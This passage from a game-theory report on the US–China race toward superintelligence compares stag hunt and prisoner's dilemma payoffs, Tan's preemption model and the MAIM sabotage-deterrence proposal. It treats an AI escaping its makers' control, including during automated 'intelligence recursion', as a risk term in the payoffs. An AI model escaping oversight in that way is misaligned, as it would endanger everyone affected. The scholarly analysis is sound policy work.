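Katzke and Futerman derive the stag hunt from the assumptions behind the case for racing. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They then argue that a state with these beliefs should expect trouble at three successive points.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the AI project before it is finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike that it hopes will not start an all-out war. If the project survives, its builders may lose control of the system, and a sudden jump in capability raises that risk. If they keep control, the few people who command the system have the same advantage over their own country that the country has over its rivals. They could use it to end liberal democracy in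 the United States, even if the race was meant to protect democracy from China.

In terms of Papenhausen's model, these dangers all reduce T, the value of racing alone. Suppose the three are independent, and each has a 5 percent chance of happening and would harm the racer as much as a loss of control would. The chance that at least one happens is then about 14 percent, which is above the 10 percent threshold, though each danger alone is well below it.

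However, Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and say that both countries would prefer not to build if any of the dangers has a "non-negligible" probability. A 5 percent risk is hardly negligible, but if D = 9W, it still leaves the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. Their reasoning shows that someone who believes in decisive advantage should raise their estimates of both p and D, but they don't give the numbers needed to tell whether that would push p above p*.

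They illustrate the trust dilemma with a table in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, the table gives 0 to the racer and 2 to the other side, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. But their text describes a state that races if its rival does, so those two figures are presumably reversed. If they are switched back, T is 2 and S is 0, and restraint is the better choice for a state that sees only slightly more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will hold back.

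This is the basis for their claim that verification could be "far from perfect". They say that the trust needed falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens, but that is not always true in Papenhausen's model. At a 15 percent risk, changing L from −1 to −9 widens the gap between R and P from 1.35 to 4.75, but also raises the trust needed from 63 to 89 percent. The trust needed depends on how R − T compares with P − S. Of the two values of L, −9 is the one that fits their own assumptions, since they treat being at a rival's mercy as equal to loss of control. On those assumptions, imperfect verification is good enough only if the danger is very high. At a 50 percent risk, for example, a state would need 38 percent confidence.

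Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends more on their practical case for verification. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general fits this description, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would not, because it would need enormous data centers that satellites can see and no economy would depend on it yet. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could provide further checks.

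Katzke and Futerman wrote that in December 2024, and it assumes a separate project that inspectors can recognize. The companies now pursuing superintelligence also sell AI to the public, so an inspector who found a huge data center would still have to determine whether it was training a commercial product or something more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman note that the task would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

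### Stopping and slowing down are different games

In Papenhausen's model, a joint pause means nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody can lose the race. Many real proposals, including Amodei's call for pacing, would only slow development down. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues is closer to these, because its two countries choose only how fast to go. One is certain to build artificial general intelligence. Both countries choose once, at the same time and with the same information.

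Let c be the shared cost if either accelerates, and x the chance that a country which holds back alone still comes first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (value of first place − value of second place) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. In the example from the first section, it is (0.5 − 0.25) × (10 − 2) = 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost c is below 2, and what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, here a stag hunt, if c is above 2. If the rival accelerates, the shared cost doesn't affect a country's choice, just as D doesn't, because the rival has already exposed both countries to it. The trust needed to hold back is 2/c, or 67 percent when c is 3.

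But here fear of losing does change the type of game. If both countries hold back, each still has an even chance of coming second, and accelerating is a way to avoid that. Abraham and colleagues assume that second place has some positive value, because the loser can adopt the winner's technology. If a government instead valued second place at −8, the left side would be 0.25 × 18 = 4.5, and a shared harm of 3 would no longer be enough to prevent a prisoner's dilemma.

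Roussel and colleagues' model works in a similar way, since a state that "pauses" still has some chance of winning, and wins safely if it does. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the harm from a disaster on the same scale. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing the disaster. For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race, their formulas imply that both race if the harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each prefers to pause even if the other is racing.

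That last result is consistent with the cancelling of D because a careful state, unlike one that has stopped altogether, can still finish ahead of a racing rival. It has an 18 percent chance of doing so in this model, and each time it does, it prevents a possible disaster, so taking care is worth something even against a racer. The boundaries also depend on how much the winner gains over the loser. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

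So hostility should be a bigger obstacle to an agreement on pacing than to an agreement to stop, because a slower race still has a loser. But a full stop has this advantage only while both sides expect the stop to last. If they expect to resume racing in two years, each has to worry about being behind at the restart and losing.

### Adding relative gains

Papenhausen's players care only about their own results. The model can also include r, the weight on a rival's payoff in the relative-gains formula above. A safe win for a lone racer is then worth W + rW, because the rival's loss of W now counts as a partial gain. A disaster costs only D − rD, because the rival suffers too. Putting these into the condition for racing alone gives a new threshold, which is an extension of the essay's model and not a result from it:

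p* = (1 + r)W / ((1 + r)W + (1 − r)D)

| Concern for relative gains (r) | p* when D = 9W |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |

A government with an r of 0.8 would rather race alone than join a pause until the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent. Ash's figure is therefore also right for a government that thinks extinction is nine times as bad as victory is good, but minds a rival's success almost as much as its own failure. At an r of 1, a government would prefer a pause only if catastrophe were certain, and the game is zero-sum again.

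Relative gains also make the threshold depend on L again. With an r of 0.5 and L = −9, a lone racer's safe win is worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and a disaster is worth −4.5, so p* rises to 55 percent. The more a rival would suffer from losing, the more a player with a high r wants to make it lose. A player's own fear of losing, by contrast, raises only the trust needed.

### Two sides with different estimates

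The models in Papenhausen and in Abraham and colleagues both assume that the two players share one estimate of the danger. But one government may put the risk at 5 percent and the other at 15 percent. With W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9, the government that estimates 5 percent does best by racing, whatever its rival does. The other government would like a joint pause, but it knows its rival will race, and its best reply is to race too. Both therefore race, just as they would if both put the risk at 5 percent.

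Yet even the more confident government would prefer a joint pause, worth 0, to a joint race, worth −0.45 by its own estimate. It would most like to race alone, which it values at 0.5. A treaty could deter it from racing if the penalty for breaking the treaty were greater than 0.5. Evidence could also deter it by raising its estimate of the chance of disaster above 10 percent. A unilateral pause by the worried government would not deter it unless the pause itself served as evidence of the danger.

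Two governments that both fear a disaster can still end up racing. If both see a 15 percent risk, each needs to be 63 percent sure that the other will pause before it should pause itself. A government that sees a 40 percent chance that its rival is secretly confident should race, even if it expects every worried rival to pause. It should also race if it suspects that its rival has this kind of doubt about it. Raising both sides' risk estimates is therefore not enough if each side keeps its estimate private. Abraham and colleagues ask for ways to establish common knowledge, so that each country knows the risk and knows that the other knows it.

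Fudenberg and Koh study a version of this doubt in a race between two firms, either of which might be a "crazy type" that never stops. They consider a point in the race where each sane firm would rather stop if the other did. If the firms have little confidence that their rival is sane, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they are moderately confident, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria. If they are highly confident, the chance that two sane firms race forever becomes very small.

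Detecting a rival's stop faster doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by continuing until it sees the other stop. If both firms wait this way, neither stops first. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only when detection becomes fast enough. An inspection system that takes months to report might be worse than its designers expect.

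### AI that pays before superintelligence

In Papenhausen's model, nobody earns anything until someone wins. Real developers earn money from each new generation of AI, and a country that pauses gives up some of that income. Abraham and colleagues model this as a race over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and in each round that it doesn't, both countries collect an interim return that depends on their pace.

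Small returns earned before AGI arrives can change whether a country does better by accelerating. In the earlier example with a shared cost of 3, joint restraint is worth 6 and accelerating alone is worth 5. Suppose each round lasts a year and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each one, so that on average nine rounds of interim returns come first. If a country that accelerates alone earns 0.12 more per round than it would under joint restraint, it gains about 1.08 along the way, which outweighs the 1 it loses at the end. A yearly bonus worth about 1 percent of first place is therefore enough to stop the game from being a stag hunt. The same arithmetic can favor restraint if customers pay more for carefully made systems.

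When the countries choose repeatedly, they can also punish each other for accelerating. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Suppose the shared loss is only 1, which gave a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose once, and that interim returns are the same whether both hold back or both accelerate. With the same 10 percent chance that AGI arrives, a country that accelerated first would now have to earn almost 0.9 extra in that round to benefit from doing so. Restraint can therefore last even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that each country can see what the other is doing and AGI is unlikely to arrive before the punishment does.

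Fudenberg and Koh treat the interim income as a stream of profits that rises with a firm's own technology and falls with its rival's. In their model, developing more advanced systems is dangerous, but using existing ones is safe. A firm that stops developing therefore keeps its present business, which makes stopping more attractive than in a model where a pause is worth nothing. With its rival's technology held fixed, a firm keeps developing as long as the percentage growth in profits from development exceeds the hazard rate of a disaster that would end those profits. If development adds 20 percent a year to profits, the firm continues when the yearly hazard is 5 percent but prefers to stop when it is 25 percent.

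When firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race in this model always ends by the point where that comparison starts to favor stopping for two level firms. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If firms learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Even when they learn immediately, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, so it will accept yearly risks that no government using D = 9W would tolerate.

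### When the loser's system is dangerous too

D also cancels only if we assume that the winner's system alone can cause a disaster. If the loser later finishes its own system, joining the race adds a second system that could cause one. Suppose that when the winner's system stays under control, the loser's later escapes with probability k. With L = −W, the advantage of racing over pausing when the rival races becomes (1 − p)(W − kD). This advantage depends on D again, and pausing is the better reply when k is greater than W/D, which is 11 percent in the example.

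If both p and k are 15 percent, a joint race has a 28 percent chance of disaster and is worth about −2.5 to each player, while pausing alone is worth −2.2. Each player then does best by pausing, whatever the other does. This is the harmony game from the first section, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* allows for it in a reply to a reader. If p is 5 percent and k is still 15 percent, the game is chicken, in which each player prefers to race if the other pauses, but to pause if the other races.

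Fear of losing discourages restraint here too. If defeat is as bad as disaster, so that L is −9, no value of k below 100 percent makes giving way the better choice, because a player who pauses gives up its only chance of avoiding a result it considers as bad as extinction.

The size of k depends on whether the first superintelligence could stop the second, and so on whether coming first gives a decisive advantage. A government that believes it does can ignore the loser's system, but has the most to fear from losing. A government that doubts this has less to gain from coming first and less to lose from coming second, and if it joins the race, it has a second possible disaster to worry about.

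## Deterrence by retaliation, and why a shared hazard is different

A nuclear war would also ruin both sides, and fear of one is a common explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. A shared fear of losing control of a superintelligence is not enough to deter the sides in an AI race in the same way, because deterrence also requires that someone be able to punish the forbidden act severely.

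### What mutual assured destruction requires

Mutual assured destruction is a standoff in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. Both sides must know this, and know that the other knows it, because a state that feels unsafe may strike out of fear.

Having enough weapons to destroy the enemy does not guarantee such a standoff. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gives the example of two gunfighters. Either can kill the other, but the one who shoots first survives, so each has a reason to shoot first. If both were sure to live long enough to fire back with a steady aim, neither would gain by shooting first.

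Deterrence therefore depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its rival, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the state has 200 missiles, the rival needs just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it has 400, the rival needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Schelling concludes that two equal arsenals can be safer when they are larger. He also concludes that a missile submarine nobody can find is reassuring even when it belongs to the enemy, because an enemy that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to shoot first.

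Beliefs can upset a balance that is physically secure. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) studied how a small initial chance of attack might grow as each side worries about what the other fears. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar point about AI. A government may attack first if it believes that its rival's AI will soon be able to disarm it, even if no AI could.

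### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Destroying an enemy's cities won't bring back a country's own, so an attacker might doubt that its victim would retaliate. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave its opponent unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. American troops in Europe are an example of the first, since a Soviet invasion would have drawn the United States into the war whether it wanted to fight or not.

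Schelling's other solution is a threat that leaves something to chance. If two people are in a rowing boat and one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the threat is hard to believe. If he starts rocking the boat, the threat becomes more convincing, because the boat may tip over even if he doesn't want it to. This is called brinkmanship, and it means raising a shared risk until the other side gives way. A limited war between nuclear powers can work like this, because neither side can be sure of keeping it limited.

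The risk doesn't need to be large. Suppose a state would gain 1 by defying a threat and lose X if the punishment happened. Defiance stops being worthwhile when the chance of punishment is greater than

1/(1 + X)

If X is 9, a threat with slightly more than a 10 percent chance of punishment is enough. A small risk also means a smaller expected loss for the threatener if the threat fails. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if its rival complies and loses 20 if the punishment happens, and the rival has a 10 percent chance of defying any threat. Threatening certain punishment is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening an 11 percent chance is worth 0.9 − 0.22 = 0.68.

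### The security dilemma

Even states that want only to be safe can frighten each other into an arms race. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined the security dilemma as one in which many of the steps a state can take to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

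The dilemma is more severe when attack is easier than defense, and when weapons for attack look like weapons for defense. It is worst when both are true, because a peaceful state then arms itself just as an aggressor would. Jervis's nuclear example of this worst case is a world in which each side has vulnerable missiles aimed at the other's missiles. Missiles on submarines that nobody can find are much safer, because they can punish an attack but are poorly suited to destroying the other side's submarines.

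Jervis also stresses how much a state loses if it holds back and its rival does not, which is S in the payoff tables. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. In the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

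AI could fall into Jervis's most dangerous category if the first superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, because attack would be easy and S very low. Offensive and defensive projects would also be hard to tell apart. A country that paused but kept its data centers ready to catch up with a cheater would look much like one preparing to cheat. If followers could catch up within months, however, S would be higher and a government could afford to wait.

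### Building weapons and using them

States raced to build nuclear weapons and then refrained from using them on each other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains this by treating building and striking as separate games. The building game uses the payoffs from the first example in this report, and the striking game's payoffs assume that a first strike weakens the enemy's retaliation without preventing it.

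| Payoff | A's situation | Building | Striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| T | A acts alone | 1 | −2 |
| P | Both act | −1 | −4 |
| S | A holds back and B acts | −2 | −5 |

Building is a prisoner's dilemma, but striking is a stag hunt, because a lone attacker suffers retaliation and gets −2 instead of the 0 it would get by holding back. If B is going to strike anyway, A does slightly better by striking too, since it may destroy some of the weapons aimed at it and so lose 4 instead of 5. By the earlier trust calculation, A should hold back if 2q is greater than 1 − q, where q is the chance that B will hold back, so A only needs to be more than 33 percent sure that B will do so.

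If retaliation were perfectly secure, striking would be a harmony game. A strike would destroy none of the weapons aimed at A, so it would not reduce A's losses even if B attacked. If striking also had any drawback of its own, A would do better not to strike, whatever B did. As Papenhausen notes, no real force is perfectly secure. At the opposite extreme, if a first strike could wipe out B's forces and A gained anything by it, T would rise above 0 and striking would become a prisoner's dilemma too.

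Papenhausen quotes Hunter Ash, who argues for racing and thinks AI has no such second stage. A country can build nuclear weapons and leave them in their silos, but with AGI, Ash writes, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." If a rival secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, it is too late for the loser to retaliate by building its own.

Papenhausen replies that the AI race is still a stag hunt if the risk of disaster is high enough. Both views can be right, because the AI race can have the same order of payoffs as the striking game even though nobody can retaliate.

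### An accident in place of a threat

Threats and accidents can produce the same order of payoffs because the same arithmetic applies to both. Schelling's 1/(1 + X) is the threshold p* = W/(W + D) from the previous section, with W = 1 and D = X. A large enough risk makes a player hold back, whether it comes from an enemy's threat or a fault in the player's own AI.

But in a nuclear standoff, the threatened state can make an attack less attractive by hiding more submarines, hardening its silos or putting troops in the way. Pausing AI development does not lower a rival's chance of losing control of its AI, nor does it add a penalty for racing.

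A nuclear state that doesn't strike first also still has its missiles, and as long as they deter its rival, neither side suffers the disaster. A state that pauses AI development, by contrast, is still exposed to its rival's accident, as we saw when D cancelled out.

Nuclear weapons could still deter some uses of superintelligence if the winner's AI could not neutralize them. The winner might not invade a nuclear-armed country, for the same reasons as today. But deterrence would not protect anyone from an accident, because an AI that had escaped its makers' control would not obey their orders to hold back.

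### Tan's preemption model

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, a finance researcher, takes the contrast with nuclear weapons furthest. Tan models the end of a race, when either of two players could deploy AGI. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower.

Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and m the follower's share of the value. As before, p is the chance of disaster and D its cost to each player. The two payoffs are:

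Leader: (1 − m)(1 − p)V − pD − I

Follower: m(1 − p)V − pD

Both payoffs contain −pD, because the follower suffers the leader's accident too. Subtracting one from the other removes that term, so leading is better than following whenever V is greater than

I / ((1 − 2m)(1 − p))

This threshold does not depend on D. The leader can still expect to lose by deploying, however, and does so unless V is greater than

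(I + pD) / ((1 − m)(1 − p))

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". A player there deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects to lose more as the follower. For example, suppose V is 10, I is 1, D is 100, p is 15 percent and the winner takes everything, so m is 0. The leader expects 8.5 − 15 − 1 = −7.5, while the follower expects −15.

In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits gets about 0 if its rival also waits. Let p now be the chance that a first strike fails to disarm the enemy. A first strike is then worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds (I + pD)/(1 − p), a threshold that rises with D. When D is 100, the threshold is about 19 if p is 15 percent, and 910 if secure retaliation raises p to 90 percent. The prospect of a more destructive nuclear war therefore discourages attack, whereas in Tan's AI race a worse disaster only widens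 the suicide region.

In an article for the Lowy Institute, Tan concludes that mutually assured destruction no longer deters anyone in an AI race and is "merely a baseline condition". He expects the United States and China to race despite knowing the danger, because each considers certain defeat worse.

If each player thinks it is the safer developer, the cost of disaster affects the decision again, but it gives both players a reason to race. Suppose a player puts its own risk at 10 percent and its rival's at 20. With the cost of disaster, D, at 100, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 10, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The player would accept the deployment cost of 1 to keep its rival from going first, even if the AGI had no other value.

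### When both sides can wait

Tan's result depends on what a player gets by waiting. A player who waits gets the follower's payoff only if its rival has already deployed. If both wait, both get 0.

Jervis describes an older version of this omission. In 1903, a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favored building but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

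Adding that possibility to Tan's model changes the conclusion. In the suicide region, deploying alone is by definition worth less than 0, so each player would prefer that neither deploy. In the example above, R is 0, T is −7.5 and S is −15. If both try to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, P is −11.25. This is a stag hunt, and each player should wait if it thinks there is at least a 33 percent chance that the other will wait.

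The table compares three sizes of disaster, keeping V at 10, I at 1, p at 15 percent and m at 0.

| D | V at which leading beats following | V at which deploying breaks even | Value of deploying alone | Trust needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 6 | None is enough |
| 100 | 1.2 | 18.8 | −7.5 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 178 | −142.5 | 3% |

The prospect of a bigger disaster still doesn't change the choice of a player who knows its rival is about to deploy. But if both can wait, it makes waiting the better choice even when they trust each other much less. Tan argues that a "warning shot", a limited AI accident that raised everyone's estimate of D, would do little to slow the race. That holds if each side is sure the other will go ahead. If they are unsure, the same accident could persuade both to stop, especially if each knew that the other had also raised its estimate.

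Tan contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, in which two countries choose their pace at the same time. His begins with the race already under way, when the rival's acceleration is the default. He also leaves to later research the question of how much the option to wait is worth. His model therefore shows why a player would deploy if its rival were about to, but it doesn't show that two players would race if both could wait.

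The players could still stop waiting later, because Tan assumes that the risk of disaster falls as safety research continues. In the example with D at 100, deploying alone becomes profitable once p falls below about 8 percent. Each player then has a reason to deploy just before the other, and a player who foresees this may want to start rushing early. Tan expects inspections to calm the race while they show that the rival is far from ready, but to set off a rush to deploy if they show that it is close. A joint pause may therefore need the most support just as AI is becoming safer.

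### Making racing itself costly

To restore deterrence, someone has to impose a penalty that falls only on the player who races. Tan proposes that a regulator require developers to pay a deposit before they deploy AGI, which they would lose if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that the deposit should be 2D, enough to cover the harm to both players. He concedes that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

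The penalty could be far smaller if it were certain to apply. Tan describes a deposit that the developer loses for deploying without a certificate, even if no accident follows, but in his formula the developer loses it only with probability p. In the example with D at 100, leading is better than following by 7.5. A penalty that applied 15 percent of the time would have to exceed 50 to remove that advantage, while one that always applied would only have to exceed 7.5. Penalizing the act of racing therefore requires a much smaller penalty than penalizing its worst result, after which there might be nobody left to collect it.

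Tan also suggests sharing the prize, which makes losing more bearable. In the same example, his formula would require the winner to give the follower about 48 percent of the value. A contract might bind a company to do this, but a state with a decisive advantage could refuse.

No regulator has authority over the United States and China, so any penalty on one of them would probably have to come from the other. If winning would put the racing state beyond punishment, the other would have to respond before the race ended. To deter the racing state, the other would need to be able to detect the project in time and act even if the racing state tried to stop it, and the racing state would have to know that it could do both.

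Such a threat could be easier to believe than nuclear retaliation, because stopping a rival's AI project halfway protects the country that does it, while a country that has already lost its cities gains little by striking back. In Papenhausen's example, a state that pauses while its rival races expects a payoff of −1.4 if the risk of disaster is 5 percent and −2.2 if it is 15 percent. Stopping the rival would raise that payoff to 0, so the state would have reason to act if a response that was sure to work harmed it less than the loss it avoided.

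The response could rely on Schelling's kind of risk. In Papenhausen's example, racing alone is worth 0.5 when the risk of disaster is 5 percent. If the attempt also carried slightly more than a 5 percent chance of starting a war as bad as a loss of control, the racer would expect to lose by racing. But the state making the threat would face the same risk of war if the racer went ahead anyway. Sabotage might stop the project with less harm to both.

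## Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan for stopping a rival's AI project before it succeeds is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. A state that expects this has less reason to make the bid.

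The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) instead compares MAIM to American efforts to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

### Why a state would attack, and how

A state might sabotage a rival's project because it fears that superintelligence would give the rival a decisive advantage. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure it, since Russia, for example, would not stake its survival on American assurances. A state might also intervene because it fears that the rival will lose control of the system, a reason that would apply even to the rival's allies.

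Both fears are greatest during what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. A recursion would extend the leader's lead and leave people with little oversight of the systems their AI was designing.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could carry out the sabotage. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most labs have weak security, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

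Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* arranges the attacks on an escalation ladder, from cyberattacks to covert damage to data centers, missile strikes and finally nuclear attacks. A state would normally start low, which gives the other side time to negotiate before the next step.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to keep the standoff stable. States would discuss which projects they consider threatening and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as preparation for a bid for dominance. Inspections and location-reporting chips would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to last only some years, until states can replace it with a system they can verify more reliably.

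### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is to encourage this standoff, so that the United States and China advance slowly together while each can still sabotage the other. Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the original paper blurred the two. A reply beneath their article agreed that the paper could have been clearer. It described the recommendation as keeping AI projects vulnerable even as technology makes them easier to protect.

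Someone who accepts the prediction that China will attack American data centers may still reject the recommendation, and want to prevent the attack rather than make it easier. Delaney's practical advice therefore depends on which outcome the reader prefers. Supporters of MAIM could build data centers in remote places, stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, and make China more aware of the dangers of a race. Those who prefer an American lead could harden the data centers, spread training over many sites, and threaten severe retaliation for sabotage.

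Delaney says the choice between racing and MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one led by the United States. Suppose a safe American-led future is worth 100 and a safe shared one 80, while war and loss of control are both worth 0. If researchers have a 60 percent chance of making AI safe in a race and a 90 percent chance under MAIM, racing is worth 60 and MAIM is worth 72 if it stays peaceful. MAIM is then better only if its chance of causing a war is below about 17 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but two people who agree about AI's dangers can disagree about sabotage because they differ on the risk of war or the value of a shared future.

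### Delaney's three premises

Delaney divides the prediction into three premises and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones hold. He assumes that the United States is ahead, but notes that the same logic would apply if China were. He also notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia can't compete in AI.

The first premise is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Delaney gives this a 70 percent probability. The best reason to believe it is that automated research could produce a decisive advantage, and China's intelligence services would probably notice this happening. The earlier objection that enough nuclear weapons might survive to deter the United States counts against it.

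Second, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack and delay American AI development by at least six months. China could not trust an American promise to respect its sovereignty, because nobody could enforce the promise once the United States had a decisive advantage. But China would also fear that attacks, especially on American soil, would start a war with a nuclear power.

The third premise, also at 60 percent, is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney expects the American public to care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. If China were worried enough to attack, it might also agree to restrain its own AI. The main reason for doubt is that American developers might be able to continue in underground or scattered data centers, in which case the attacks might not force the United States to choose.

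Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) that this process slows AI development by at least six months. The slowdown may not last much longer than that, because either country could still try to build superintelligence in secret.

The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China acts and the United States continues anyway, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. Making China more worried about American superintelligence would raise both this chance and the chance of a slowdown. If the first two premises each rose to 90 percent and the third stayed at 60 percent, the chance of a slowdown would rise to 49 percent and the chance of a confrontation to 32 percent.

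### When a threat of sabotage works

Delaney's figures do not show what would lead either government to attack or back down. The following example, which is not from any of the works above, spells out those choices.

One state, the builder, is close to building a superintelligence worth 100 to it and −100 to its rival. If the builder stops, both get 0. The rival can attack the project, which would stop it for good with probability s. Whether or not the attack succeeds, each side has an expected loss of x from war.

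If the rival does nothing, it gets −100. If it attacks, it expects −100(1 − s) − x. Attacking is the better choice, so the threat is credible, if

100s > x

A builder that goes ahead and faces an attack expects 100(1 − s) − x, while one that stops gets 0. The threat therefore deters the builder if

100(1 − s) < x

Both conditions can hold only if s is above one half. If sabotage succeeds 80 percent of the time, any war cost between 20 and 80 satisfies both. At 60 percent, the range is 40 to 60. At 40 percent, the war cost would have to be above 60 to deter the builder but below 40 for the rival to attack, which is impossible.

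MAIM therefore depends partly on the danger of war. If x is too small, the builder goes ahead anyway, and if x is too large, the rival won't attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) identified the first half of this problem. In the passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, it argues that a state loses about as much by halting AI development as by suffering a MAIM attack, because it loses its program either way. If x were 0, a builder with any chance of surviving the attack would indeed go ahead.

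Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less risky methods. A state can also lose more by being attacked than by halting, since a state that halts keeps its data centers for ordinary work. If s is 80 percent and x is 5, the builder expects to gain 15 by going ahead, but it would stop if a successful attack also destroyed hardware worth more than about 19.

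### What the result depends on

The one-half threshold assumes that both sides have equal stakes. If the builder would gain G from superintelligence and the rival would lose L, the chance that sabotage succeeds, s, must be greater than G/(G + L). When the builder would gain 100 and the rival would lose 300, sabotage needs only a 25 percent chance of success.

Evidence that superintelligence could be disastrous for both sides also makes deterrence easier, especially if it convinces the builder. Suppose the superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of escaping control, in which case each side would lose 900. If both sides believe this, the builder expects to gain only 50 by building it, the rival expects to lose 140, and the threshold falls to 26 percent. If only the rival believes it, the threshold is 42 percent.

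The example also assumes that war would harm both sides equally. If the harm were 80 for the builder and only 20 for the rival, the rival's threat could be credible and effective even with a 30 percent chance of success. A builder would try to reverse this by promising heavy retaliation, to increase the harm the rival would suffer from attacking.

The builder must also have something to gain by stopping. If it expects the rival to win the race whenever its own project ends, stopping and being stopped are both worth −100. With s at 80 percent, the war cost must then exceed 40 to deter it, up from 20 before. A state that demands a halt is therefore less likely to get one if it continues its own project.

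Finally, the example assumes that a successful attack ends the project. If the builder can repair its data centers and start again, the rival may have to succeed several times. If each attack has an 80 percent chance of success, the rival has a 51 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row and a 41 percent chance of succeeding four times in a row.

### Why the ladder helps

A state could use the lower steps of the ladder without much risk of war, but that also makes them less threatening to the builder. The next table keeps the prize at 100 and uses invented figures for three kinds of attack. The last row shows a rival that tries them in order until one works.

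| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Expected war cost to each side | Rival's gain from attacking | Builder's payoff from going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 30% | 2 | 28 | 68 |
| Covert physical sabotage | 50% | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Missile strike | 80% | 50 | 30 | −30 |
| All three in order | 93% | 30 | 63 | −23 |

A rival limited to one kind of attack would choose covert sabotage, which is worth 35 to it, but the builder would still go ahead. The full ladder is better for the rival than any single attack, and it deters the builder. The ladder has a lower expected loss from war than a missile strike alone, because the rival often succeeds before it needs missiles.

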